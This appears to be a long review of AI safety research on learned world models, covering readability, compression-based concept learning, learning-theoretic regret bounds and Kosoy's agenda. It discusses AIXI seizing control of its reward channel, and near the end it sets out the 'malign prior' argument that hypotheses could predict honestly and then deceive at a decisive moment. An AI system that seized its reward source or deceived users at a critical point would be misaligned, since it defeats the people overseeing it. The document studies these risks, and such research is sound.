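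ARC-AGI-3 games are also deterministic and proceed in discrete steps, unlike much of the real world. Rodionov leaves open how to scale the method to real-world domains. One way to handle messier domains is to write only part of the model as code. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains a program that controls the state of a visual world, and a neural network turns that state into video. People can inspect the program, but what the network has learned about how things look remains hard to read.

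### How much code people could read

Reading PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge once, at ten seconds a line, would take about 11 hours, and the model covers only how a few kinds of object move in one old video game. Programmers work with much longer programs, but people wrote most of those. If an AI needed only ten lines for each of the 20,000 words that Byrnes says an adult knows, its model would have 200,000 lines. Ten is probably far too few, since PoE-World needed thousands of lines to model objects such as ladders, platforms and a skull.

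Researchers often present readability as an advantage of code without measuring it. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls such world models "interpretable". *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), which describes another system that writes a single program, expresses confidence that the approach will lead to interpretable agents. Khan and colleagues give human interpretation, editing and verification as aims of the field, but their main experiments measure prediction and planning. The main experiments of Piriyakulkij and colleagues measure the same things, and Rodionov's comparison involved no human participants.

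The apartment experiments showed that people can see how a model works and still miss its mistakes, so the assumption needs testing. Researchers could plant an error in a learned program, such as a recipe that omits the table it requires, and ask programmers to find it. They could repeat the test on longer programs, and on copies with the names removed, to find out how much of the readability comes from the code and how much from the names people supplied.

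## Fixing the meaning of a hypothesis's parts in advance

Crafter gave its learners named quantities such as "stone", but the real world doesn't come with such a list. A designer who wants to know what the parts of a learned world model stand for has to fix their meaning before learning starts, either by writing part of the model by hand or by choosing a format that leads the learner to divide the world into the same parts people would.

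### Finding diamonds in a world model

A traditional example in AI safety is an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The alignment researcher Kehrenberg points out that this goal would be easy to write down if people could read the AI's world model. One function would take a state of the world and return the mass of diamond in it. Another would take a state and an action and return the next state. A planner could then try every sequence of actions up to some length and choose the one that leads to the most diamond. This would be hopelessly slow, but people would know the AI's goal.

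Making diamonds would be a terrible goal, because an AI that cared only about diamonds would kill everyone to make more. Kehrenberg uses it as an example because success would be easy to recognize, since the AI would make real diamonds and not, for example, photographs of them. Nobody can give AIXI such a goal, because AIXI maximizes the reward it expects to receive, and it can do that by taking control of whatever sends the reward.

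The hard part is the function that finds the diamonds. One crude approach is to show the AI three diamonds and see which parts of its model respond to all of them. Kehrenberg doubts this would be reliable, and it works only if the model has a part for diamonds. He is fairly optimistic that most learners would have one, because diamonds are physical things. He is less hopeful about "friendship" or "defer to the human programmers", since people may share such concepts only because evolution gave them similar brains.

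### A computer inside the simulation

In Solomonoff induction, a single program determines both the state of the world and how it changes, and the learner can choose any program. Kehrenberg considers a setup in which people write the rules for how the world changes. They supply a quantum chemistry simulator, which calculates how atoms behave, and the learner can't alter it. The learner searches only for an initial state of the simulator and for *bridging laws*, rules that turn the simulated state into predicted observations. The learner receives no data while the simulator runs, so the initial state has to contain everything needed to predict all the observations.

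The designer intends the initial state to represent the Earth atom by atom, including the AI's camera. The simulator would move the atoms forward in time, and the bridging laws would locate the camera and determine what light reaches it. People would find diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in the right arrangement. Kehrenberg grants that the plan would require an absurd amount of computing power and asks whether it would work even with that much.

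He thinks it would fail, because a simulator that can handle anything made of atoms can also handle a computer. The search could settle on an initial state that contains a computer and no Earth. The simulator would run this computer, and the bridging laws would extract the predictions from its memory. The simulated computer could use a better model of the world that doesn't use equal computation for every atom and that includes gravity, which quantum chemistry ignores.

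The AI's predictions would then be excellent, but the simulated atoms would no longer correspond to atoms in the world. The function that counts diamonds would still return a number, perhaps zero, but it would be unrelated to real diamonds. Whatever the AI knew about diamonds would be in the simulated computer's memory, in a format that nobody chose. As with Solomonoff's programs, people would have to read an opaque program to find that knowledge, and this one would be running inside a chemistry simulation.

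Kehrenberg expects this because only a small share of the initial states and bridging laws that fit the data seem to use the simulator as intended. The search compares predictions with observations, and that comparison does not favour the intended meaning. A preference for short hypotheses would probably make matters worse, because a description of a computer and its program could be far shorter than a list of the positions of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. The designer might be able to forbid computers in the initial state, but Kehrenberg predicts that the search would then find some other unintended use of the simulator.

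Nobody can run this experiment, so his conclusion is a prediction. But it assumes only that the format can express general computation and that the score doesn't depend on what a hypothesis's parts mean. Many formats meet the first condition without anyone intending it. For example, people have built working computers out of patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all follow one short rule.

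### A format that training cannot misuse

Kehrenberg contrasts this with the convolutional neural network, which is often used for images. In an ordinary network, a layer that turns a 32-by-32 image into another of the same size can have a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels, or 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer might have only nine. It slides a three-by-three window across the image and uses the same nine weights to combine the pixels at each position. If it learns to respond to a vertical edge in one corner, it will respond the same way to that edge elsewhere, except perhaps at the borders of the image.

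No choice of the nine weights can break this rule, so training can't undermine the designer's intention that the layer treat all positions alike. But the format doesn't determine whether the weights detect edges, fur or something that people have no name for. The example shows that a designer can guarantee a relation between parts of a model, which is easier than guaranteeing that one part stands for diamonds.

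Designers have had less success when they gave a part a purpose without preventing other uses. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a network with memory cells meant to store information over time. They warned that early in training the network would tend to "abuse" these cells, for example by using them to add a constant. More recently, Anthropic changed how neurons respond to their inputs, to encourage each neuron to represent a single concept. According to Kehrenberg, this ultimately failed and the researchers moved on to another method.

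### Storing each pattern once

In December 2025, Kehrenberg proposed *modular induction*, which aims to find a format whose most compact hypothesis divides into parts that match human concepts. The designer doesn't assign meanings to particular parts. Kehrenberg started from the idea that categories save space. A learner with a category for oak trees can store what oaks have in common once, and then store only the differences for each tree. To simplify the problem, he considered a world where nothing changes and the learner can see every detail.

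His first scheme was for still lifes in the Game of Life, which are patterns that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells. The scheme stores a repeated pattern once, as a *prototype*, and replaces each copy with a pointer and a location. Prototypes can include other prototypes, so a "beehive with tail" can consist of a pointer to the beehive and a few extra cells. The top-level prototype is the whole grid. The learner searches every possible file in this format and keeps the shortest one that reproduces the grid.

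Suppose a 64-by-64 grid contains 50 beehives. Locating a cell takes 12 bits, so listing all 300 live cells takes 3,600. A prototype for the beehive might take 24 bits, 12 for the size of the box and 12 for the cells inside. The 50 locations take another 600, for a total of 624. The shorter file is also easier to read, because it has an entry for the beehive and shows where each one is.

The scheme recognizes only exact copies. A beehive with tail can be put together in four ways, not counting rotations, and the scheme can't group these into one category. It also can't represent the idea of a "spaceship", which is any pattern that moves and returns to its original shape. Two oak trees can't match, because they differ in almost every atom.

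### Why the cheapest prototype is the whole world

To handle oaks, Kehrenberg replaced exact copying with *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*. K(I | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs I when given P as input, so it is small when P already contains most of what is needed to build I. The cost of a concept with prototype P and instances I₁, I₂ and so on is

$$K(P)+\sum_i\big(K(I_i\mid P)+c_i\big)$$

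Here *cᵢ* is bookkeeping information, such as an instance's location. The learner divides the world into concepts in whatever way gives the lowest total cost.

Suppose that a typical oak takes 1,000 bits to describe, and each of three particular oaks takes another 200 bits plus 10 bits of bookkeeping. If the learner describes the typical oak only once, the total is 1,000 + 3 × 210 = 1,630 bits. Describing each tree from scratch takes 3,630 bits, so it seems the learner should discover the concept of an oak.

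In fact the cheapest solution is a single concept whose prototype is the entire world and whose only instance is also the entire world. A program that receives the world as input and has to output the world is extremely short, so the total is little more than K(world). Dividing the world into concepts can't do better, because, apart from small corrections,

$$K(P\,I_1I_2\ldots)\le K(P)+\sum_i K(I_i\mid P)$$

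The left side is the length of the shortest program that produces the prototype and all the instances together. This program need not be longer than the separate programs combined, because it could do what they do one after another. It can also be shorter. For example, if two of the three oaks lean away from the same wind, the separate programs describe the lean twice, but the joint program can describe it once.

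Kehrenberg tried many ways of making the learner divide the world into parts, and none of them worked. The program it selected might still contain a routine for oaks. But the format was supposed to help people locate such concepts, and it can't do that if it has only one part.

### A limit on the size of each part

Kehrenberg then replaced prototypes with *generating functions*, which produce instances of a concept. With no input, a function for oak leaves returns an average oak leaf, and longer inputs make it return more unusual ones. Generating functions also keep concepts more focused. A program given an apple as its prototype could easily produce parts of a textbook about apples, because the two share a lot of information. A function that generated both apples and textbooks would need details of paper and ink, so it would be more complex than a function for apples alone.

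To prevent a single function from describing everything, he put a limit θ on the complexity of each one. Larger things have to be built in stages, and each function can call the functions below it without paying for them again:

$$\text{cost}=\sum_{i=0}^{N}K(\Gamma_i\mid\Gamma_0,\ldots,\Gamma_{i-1})+\ell(\text{world})$$

Every term in the sum must be below θ. The last term is the length of the input that makes the top function, Γ_N, produce the world. Kehrenberg defends the limit by comparing it with human thought. People can't understand an airplane by considering the airflow over the whole surface at once, so they introduce ideas such as lift and use them to explain flight. He admits he has no idea what θ should be.

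This version fails if one of the functions is an interpreter for a programming language. The limit applies to functions but not to their inputs, so the learner can give the interpreter one enormous program that produces the whole world. The result is again a single unreadable program, like the one in the simulated computer's memory.

Limiting the inputs as well would prevent this, but Kehrenberg rejects the idea because the world probably contains complicated things that nobody can break down into simpler parts, and the learner needs to store them. He would rather keep interpreters out. A small enough θ would exclude any single function that was an interpreter, but the learner could probably split an interpreter across several functions that call each other. He concluded that he should probably abandon this formalization, which he had not yet tried to extend to change over time. He still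 thinks people need something like modular induction.

### A world model that people could study

Ruthenis (2025) is far more optimistic in *Research Agenda*, a plan for building a world model that isn't part of any agent. People would study this model to learn, for example, how to enhance human intelligence or how to align a more powerful AI. Ruthenis expects reading it to be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once, which is hard but doesn't require solving any deep philosophical problems.

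Ruthenis notes that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, but they can still understand complicated things in layers. They understand the body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells, and each step is simple for someone who has understood the previous ones. He infers that the universe itself has this layered structure. He then argues that the shortest complete description of the universe would have it too, because the description would store anything that several parts have in common only once, at a higher level.

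*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* uses a toy shop as an example. Suppose the descriptions of two toy cars and a doll each use 3 bits to mark the product as a toy, and each car's description uses 4 more to mark it as a car. Each product also has 10 bits of its own details. Stored separately, the descriptions take 47 bits. If the learner stores "toy" once for all three products and "car" once for both cars, they take 37 bits and form a hierarchy. Ruthenis notes that the separated pieces may mean little alone. The piece for "toy" contains only what must be added to "product" to make it a toy, so a reader must combine it with everything above it in the hierarchy to understand it.

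To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people know, such as Python. The most compact model might need concepts unlike any people have now, but the program would first have to define them in Python, and the shortest definitions would build them up in simple steps. A reader who met an unfamiliar term could trace it back through these steps to ordinary Python and then work forwards again. Ruthenis thinks this rules out a neural network as the shortest description, because the program would have to list every weight.

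He also blames the long record of failure in symbolic AI on the search methods rather than the format of the result. It is hard to find a good symbolic model by moving from one symbolic model to a slightly better one, but his plan allows the learning process to use any representation along the way, provided that the final output is a symbolic model.

Ruthenis's plan has three parts, and he is furthest along with learning a higher-level concept from a fixed set of variables. This part draws on research into natural latents, which looks for information shared by different parts of a system. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* explains why a fixed set of variables isn't enough, using the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the Game of Life. A glider occupies different cells as it moves, so the learner also has to recognize the same object in new places. To do this,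 it must already know which objects to look for, but it needs many examples of an object to learn about it. The remaining part is choosing the examples, and Ruthenis says in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* that he hasn't done much work on it. He still thought a small group could solve the whole problem in three to five years.

### Whether people can read their own world models

Ruthenis treats the human mind as proof that a rich world model can be readable, since people can think about the contents of their own world models. A commenter thought that in most areas people can't do this. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and experienced scientists often can't explain why one project seems more promising than another.

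Ruthenis replied that every concept a person can consciously use, such as "cat" or "tree", is readable knowledge, and that together these concepts include all of science and technology. He agreed that people have to work out their own intuitions from the outside, but said that an AI's model would be extremely useful if people understood it as well as they understand their own models.

The commenter answered that science is readable because scientists have to explain it to one another, and that the steps inside one person's head may be much less readable. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that if a world model from a future GPT-10 were only as readable as a person's own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6.

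I think the commenter is right about this. A person who recognizes a cat can use the concept in a sentence, but can't write down the test their brain applies to what they see. The diamond function needs such a test. Ruthenis allows for concepts whose definitions can't be traced all the way down, and calls a model like that "symbolic enough", though he expects people would eventually be able to understand all of it.

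### Whether the plan requires solving program induction

Another commenter, who has co-written research on program induction (learning programs from data), thought the plan needed a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to the problem. Program induction systems such as DreamCoder and PoE-World have so far handled puzzles and old video games.

Ruthenis answered that almost any ambitious project sounds impossible when described in terms of the wrong field. Before cars, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour might have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. He planned to use information theory, recent work on deep learning and ideas from agent foundations rather than improve existing methods of program induction.

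The commenter wasn't persuaded, because researchers in program induction already used neural networks and had been proposing layered representations for decades. He asked whether the work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis thought this was a good challenge and offered to answer in private, so his reasons for expecting to do better aren't public. The comparison with cars shows that a new approach can succeed, but not that this one is likely to.

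Byrnes raised a different problem, that there is no end to what a world model could include. Someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could find mathematical theorems in the wrinkles, or investigate whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. He thinks only an agent that wants something can decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could make this choice by selecting the data. The model also wouldn't need to store every possible idea in advance, just as someone who knows what triangles and lightbulbs are can imagine a triangular lightbulb when they need to. That seems a reasonable answer for a model of a narrow subject such as cell biology, where Ruthenis also thinks it would be safest to start.

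### Whether compression produces readable parts

Kehrenberg found that the shortest description of the world was a single program, whereas Ruthenis expects it to be a hierarchy. These claims are compatible, because Kehrenberg's inequality compares one program with several separate programs and implies nothing about how the one program is organized inside. A commenter on Kehrenberg's proposal thought that the program, if examined closely, would turn out to call smaller functions repeatedly, since it would waste space otherwise. Ruthenis could accept both the inequality and this view of the program.

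They do disagree about Python. Kehrenberg doesn't expect a search over Python programs to give more readable models than a search over Turing machines. Ruthenis points out that translating between two general-purpose languages adds only a fixed length, that of an interpreter, and concludes that a readable translation would not be too long. But switching from Python to another language also adds only a fixed length. If a world model is billions of bits long, its shortest version can easily include a page of Python that defines another language and then continue in that language. People could read the page, as they can read the definition of a universal machine, and still be unable to read the rest.

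The argument against neural networks has a similar gap. A program doesn't have to list a network's weights if it contains the training code. It can start with an untrained network, use it to predict the next piece of data, read a short correction, adjust the weights and continue. Some file-compression programs already work this way. A short description of the world could therefore rely on a trained neural network without listing its weights.

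Ruthenis himself found a conflict between short descriptions and useful concepts. Two fair coin flips take 2 bits to record. Also recording whether the flips match makes the record 3 bits long without adding information. Many high-level facts are like this, because they depend on how the parts fit together and can't be learned from any single part. For example, a group of lit pixels can make the same shape wherever it is in the image. Aiming for the shortest description gives no reason to include such facts. He calls this an "unsolved fatal problem/small inconvenience" and suggests that facts about the *kind* of system might count as additional things to describe, though he says this idea may be confused.

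A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* objected more broadly that if the laws of physics and the starting conditions are both simple, they already give a short description of everything that happens, and adding higher levels does not shorten it. In the Game of Life, for example, a pattern of five live cells called the R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down and produces blocks, beehives and gliders on the way. The rule, the five cells and the number of steps describe this entire history without mentioning any of those objects.

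Ruthenis first replied that higher-level structure might shorten the description of the starting conditions themselves. He then conceded that this didn't answer the objection and tried another reply. The positions of particles may need infinitely many digits to specify, and the later digits gradually begin to matter. If a small error doubles every second, each extra second of accurate prediction requires one more binary digit in the starting conditions. He suggested that high-level facts about the future, such as the existence of a certain animal, could specify these digits more briefly than listing them.

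This seems doubtful if the digits are random. A fact that reveals 100 bits about random digits had only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being true, and there are too few short descriptions for many such facts to be true by luck. High-level facts would therefore usually take about as many bits to state as they save. Ruthenis's argument works only if the starting conditions have a hidden order, and he describes his reasoning as "pretty raw". To the separate objection that nobody can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary object, he replies that he needs a method only for worlds with a layered structure. That restriction is legitimate, but it assumes much of what the argument from compression was supposed to show.

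Kehrenberg's results and these objections suggest that compression alone doesn't produce parts that people can use. The commenter who raised the point about physics also suggested limiting a program's memory. A learner with limited memory or time can't follow every particle, so it would benefit from storing facts about cells and animals even if they made its description longer. This would explain why people rely on such facts, even if the shortest description doesn't contain them.

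In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski discusses another possible requirement, from Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, *condensation*. Condensation sorts information so that answering a typical question takes only a small part of it, whereas ordinary compression mixes it all together. A learner that often had to answer questions about diamonds would then benefit from keeping its information about them in one place. Kehrenberg, too, now suspects that the answer involves discarding uninteresting detail, and that requiring a learner to store the entire world exactly was a mistake.

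## Learning bounds that hold whatever the hypothesis says

If designers can't make a large hypothesis readable, they can still try to prove a limit on its errors, like the one for the coin learner. Such limits are surprisingly strong for learners that only predict, but limits for learners that act are harder to prove and depend on stronger assumptions.

### At most K wrong guesses

Suppose a program K bits long prints the sequence that a Solomonoff learner is observing. The universal prior gives this program a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The program always fits the data x, so M(x), the total weight of the programs that fit, never falls below 2⁻ᴷ.

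Before the first bit, M(x) is at most 1. The learner's probability for the next bit is the share of M(x) that belongs to programs printing that bit. If the true bit had a probability below one half, the surviving programs hold less than half of the previous total. Each step of this kind therefore more than halves M(x), and after *n* of them

$$2^{-K}\le M(x)<2^{-n}$$

So *n* can't exceed K. A learner that always guesses the more likely bit makes at most K mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever. In the earlier toy example, the program that repeats 01 is 4 bits long, so the limit is 4. The learner assigns probability 6/14 to the second bit, which is 1, and at least 5/6 to every later bit, so it makes one mistake.

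The limit on mistakes comes from letting all the hypotheses vote. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) compares this with simpler methods. A learner that tries a million hypotheses in a fixed order, moving on whenever one fails, could make 999,999 mistakes before it reaches the true one. A learner that follows the majority of the surviving hypotheses makes at most 19, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If the hypotheses are all reasonably fast programs, a computer can run the second learner without anyone having to read them.

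Most real data are noisy, so the true process gives probabilities instead of a fixed sequence. Let μ be the true distribution and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_a\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le K(\mu)\ln 2+c$$

Here *a* runs over the possible next symbols, **E** is the average over data drawn from μ, and *c* is a constant that depends on the universal machine. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total squared error is at most about 693, ignoring *c*. A step where some probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 69,300, however long the sequence. Hutter points out that the learner may never identify the true hypothesis, because others can remain indistinguishable from it, but the learner's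 predictions still become accurate.

This theorem assumes realizability, meaning here that some program computes μ. A weaker guarantee needs no such assumption. A learner's logarithmic error on a bit is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave that bit. If a hypothesis starts with weight *w*, the learner's total logarithmic error exceeds that hypothesis's total by at most log₂(1/*w*), whether or not the hypothesis is true. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, extend this to predictors outside the learner's list. They give the universal machine access to all of the learner's prior knowledge, and prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

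### Error rates on new examples

People usually train a practical system on a set of examples and want to know how often it will be wrong on new ones. *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, address this question (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The designer assigns weights P to the hypotheses before seeing the data. The learner then chooses new weights Q in any way it likes, not necessarily by Bayes' rule, and makes each prediction with a hypothesis drawn at random according to Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *n* training examples, every possible Q satisfies

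$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

KL(Q‖P), the *divergence*, measures how far the learner has moved from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, so a divergence of 500 nats corresponds to a hypothesis that takes about 721 bits to describe.

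With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 500 nats and 95% confidence, ln(2 × 100/0.05) is about 8.3, and the gap is √(508.3/20,000), or about 0.16. A system that got 5% of its training examples wrong will, with 95% confidence, get at most about 21% of new ones wrong. Raising the confidence to 99.9% barely changes the gap, because the divergence accounts for nearly all of it. With a divergence of 50,000 nats, the gap is above 1, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

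A PAC-Bayes bound assumes that all the examples, including the new ones, are independent draws from one distribution. Such a bound could have confirmed that the pneumonia network was accurate on new patients from the same hospitals. But once a hospital used the network to send asthmatic patients home, new patients would no longer come from that distribution. An AI that acts in the world is constantly changing its own data in this way.

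The bound also depends on a good choice of P. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and each possible answer for 0 is correct for the same number of them. The learner can prefer "each number goes to itself" only if its prior gives that function more weight. They conclude that "we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both", meaning that a designer can guarantee either that new errors will resemble training errors or that training errors will be low. They add that after much research it is still unclear whether bounds of this kind explain why practical neural networks work.

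### Mistakes that no one can undo

A learner that acts needs a different measure of success, because its choices affect what happens next. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines *regret* as the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's expected reward. A useful regret bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if regret over T rounds is at most √T, the average regret per round is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

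No algorithm can achieve this in every environment, because some mistakes are permanent. In Kosoy's example, an agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. It earns 1 point a round as long as it chooses *a*, but if it ever chooses *b*, it earns nothing from then on. In a second environment, *a* and *b* swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will make the wrong first move with probability at least one half in at least one of them, so its expected regret there is at least about half the number of rounds. Kosoy calls a state like the one after the wrong choice a *trap*.

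Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, as Veness and colleagues did for their context-tree agent, or by letting the agent restart after each attempt. Many algorithms with proven bounds explore by trying actions at random, so they eventually fall into every trap they encounter. Kosoy considers this unacceptable for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless engineers can train the system in a reliable simulation.

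Her solution is to let the agent hand a move to an adviser, who would normally be a person. She makes two assumptions about the adviser. The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every situation has at least some small probability, ε, of taking the best long-term action. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. The agent works like this:

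1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each move, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers plausible. If any of them implies that the adviser would never make this move here, it lets the adviser choose.
3. It updates its beliefs on what happened and on what the adviser did, and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

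In the two-action example, each action is a trap under one hypothesis, so the agent asks the adviser. The adviser chooses *a*. A competent adviser would never choose *a* under the second hypothesis, so the agent rules that hypothesis out. It has learned which action is the trap without anyone taking it, and it can choose *a* by itself from then on.

Kosoy's agent values later rewards slightly less, which gives it an effective planning horizon of H rounds. She proves that its regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and that the number of requests for help grows roughly like H^(1/4). If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the limit on regret is 1,000 times as large, and the agent makes about 10 times as many requests. The proof doesn't depend on what the hypotheses mean to people.

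Both limits do depend on the number of hypotheses. Kosoy's analysis covers only a finite list of them, each with a finite number of states and actions. A list 100 times longer raises both limits more than a thousandfold, so they are too large to be useful for a class the size of all programs of even 100 bits. The agent's safety also depends on the adviser being safe. That assumption is reasonable when the adviser is an experienced surgeon, but hard to defend when an AI is doing research that no person has done before.

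Kosoy later proposed a weaker assumption, which Steven Byrnes explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). The person may make fatal mistakes, but has to judge the chance of them accurately. They regularly report how likely they think they are to succeed or fail at a task within the next hour, day or month. The AI learns to predict both what the person would do and how they would judge the results. It might then sample five things the person might do in the next hour and carry out the one it expects them to be happiest with. If the person has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that hour, the AI's chance is at most about 5%, even if it always picks the worst sample. The AI takes over from the person only when it can show that the expected gains outweigh the extra risk.

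### Kosoy's agenda

These results belong to a larger programme, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes as an attempt to create a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Hutter's combination of Solomonoff induction and planning, and lists its problems: it is uncomputable, it has no regret bound because of traps, and its reward depends only on its own observations. She wants to replace it with a learner that computers can run and that provably behaves well. She compares this with cryptography, where a proof means that people need to check only the assumptions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the system is secure, since a user may still choose a weak password.

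Even without traps, an agent can take a very long time to learn a password. Suppose it earns points only after typing a secret string of 40 bits, and can start again after a wrong guess. A short program describes this environment, and an agent that knew the password could collect the points within 40 moves. An agent that doesn't know it needs about half a trillion attempts on average. The Solomonoff learner made at most K mistakes because each one eliminated at least half the remaining weight. A wrong password eliminates only one possibility, so a K-bit secret can take about 2ᴷ attempts to find. Kosoy thinks a good bound should treat the password as bad luck that no learner could avoid, and count only the patterns that an agent could have inferred.

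She told the interviewer Will Petillo that her programme doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody understands it mathematically, though she hopes to include it once someone does. In a comment under Byrnes's essay, she claimed that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies bounds like hers for *some* natural prior, but that researchers don't yet know how to describe that prior. If she is right, a learner with an explicit prior isn't necessarily safer than a neural network. Its advantage is that its learning rule is known, so people can prove things about it today even if every hypothesis it produces is unreadable.

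In her undated funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says her group is concentrating on three questions: how learners can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts, how agents can reason about their own computations, and what happens when several learners interact. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken up part of the programme. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, includes a request for guarantees that apply to agents running on real hardware, and cites two of Kosoy's proposed languages for hypotheses as possible starting points.

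### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Kosoy's proof for the agent with an adviser assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. This can't be true for an AI in the real world. The world contains the AI's own computer, so a complete model of the world would have to contain itself. The world also contains other agents, and if two agents each predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes.

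Kosoy and Alex Appel's answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis may describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. A hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions (one that includes every mixture of its members) instead of a single distribution. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis contains every distribution that satisfies this condition, so the even-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one no program could compute. A hypothesis can therefore be true of a world far too complicated for the learner to describe fully.

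The agent judges each action by its worst expected result among the distributions in the set. Suppose the true hypothesis implies only that button A gives between 4 and 9 points a round on average, and button B between 5 and 6. The best guaranteed average is then 5 points, from pressing B. Regret here measures how far the agent falls short of that 5, so an agent that always presses B has no regret, even if A would have given 9.

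*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for one family of these problems. In each round, the learner chooses an option and an adversary chooses how the outcome is distributed, subject to fixed rules that the learner doesn't know. The rules are linear equations relating the option to the average outcome. The learner keeps a region of combinations of options and outcomes that it considers possible. In a simple version of the algorithm, it picks the option whose worst outcome in that region is best, repeats it many times to average out the noise, and enlarges the region if the average falls outside it. It may never discover some of the rules, but only ones that the adversary's choices haven't made relevant.

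The simple version has regret of roughly T^(2/3) over T rounds, and a better one achieves roughly √T, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. Over a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak also show that no algorithm can do much better than √T. In 2021, Byrnes wondered whether infra-Bayesian learning would require too much computation, and Kosoy replied that it already had efficient algorithms in some simple cases. Kosoy and Pathak's result adds a more substantial case, but they also prove that several small generalizations of it are NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no efficient algorithm exists for them. The family has no traps, because the same options and rules apply in every round. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for a broader class of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, but nobody has combined a rich set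 of hypotheses, traps and fast computation in one theorem.

### One error at the worst moment

Solomonoff's bounds count every error equally, however serious its consequences. Hutter notes that in general nobody can determine when the errors will occur. A learner could predict correctly for ten years and then make one of its K permitted errors on the prediction that matters most. AISI similarly notes that continuing to train a system while it is in use limits average regret, but a single error can still occur and, in some settings, could cause large-scale harm.

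This would be less worrying if errors fell at random. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that under the universal prior they might not, and Mark Xu set out the argument at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The universal prior includes programs that simulate entire universes, and some universes with simple laws probably contain intelligent beings.
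2. Some of these beings could work out that people elsewhere make important decisions using the universal prior, and might want to influence those decisions.
3. They could arrange for some easily located part of their universe to display a copy of the data that such a decision-maker sees. A program that simulates their universe and reads out that part would then predict the data correctly.
4. After a long run of correct predictions, they could change the display at a moment when a false prediction would benefit them.

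Such a program doesn't need extra bits to specify when to switch to false predictions, because the simulated beings choose the moment. It might even be shorter than the honest program, which has to specify the laws of our universe and then the location of one particular camera. Wyeth observed that the location may take far more bits to specify than the laws. The beings can put their display somewhere easy to specify, and they have a reason to imitate the cameras of people whose decisions matter.

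Suppose such programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program and all make the same false prediction. The learner then assigns the true outcome a probability of about 0.1%. This adds only about 10 bits to its logarithmic error, and the false programs lose all their weight once the true outcome is observed. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, this error is well within the learner's limit, but someone may already have acted on the false prediction.

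No one knows whether these programs would outweigh the honest one. That depends on how many universes contain such beings, what they want, how many bits it takes to find their display, and the choice of universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal might help, although they make it for other reasons. If the machine has access to the information the learner has, including the location of the learner's camera, the honest program no longer needs many bits to specify this, and the beings lose much of their advantage.

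A more practical answer is that no computer could simulate a universe with a civilization in it, so a learner with limited time would never consider these programs. This seems right for the literal argument, but the broader problem could remain, because a powerful learner's hypotheses might contain something that can plan even if none of them simulates a universe. Byrnes thought that a learner that only adjusts the weights of a list of hypotheses has no room for anything with its own goals. Kosoy replied that it does, and that the problem takes the form of malign hypotheses in the prior.

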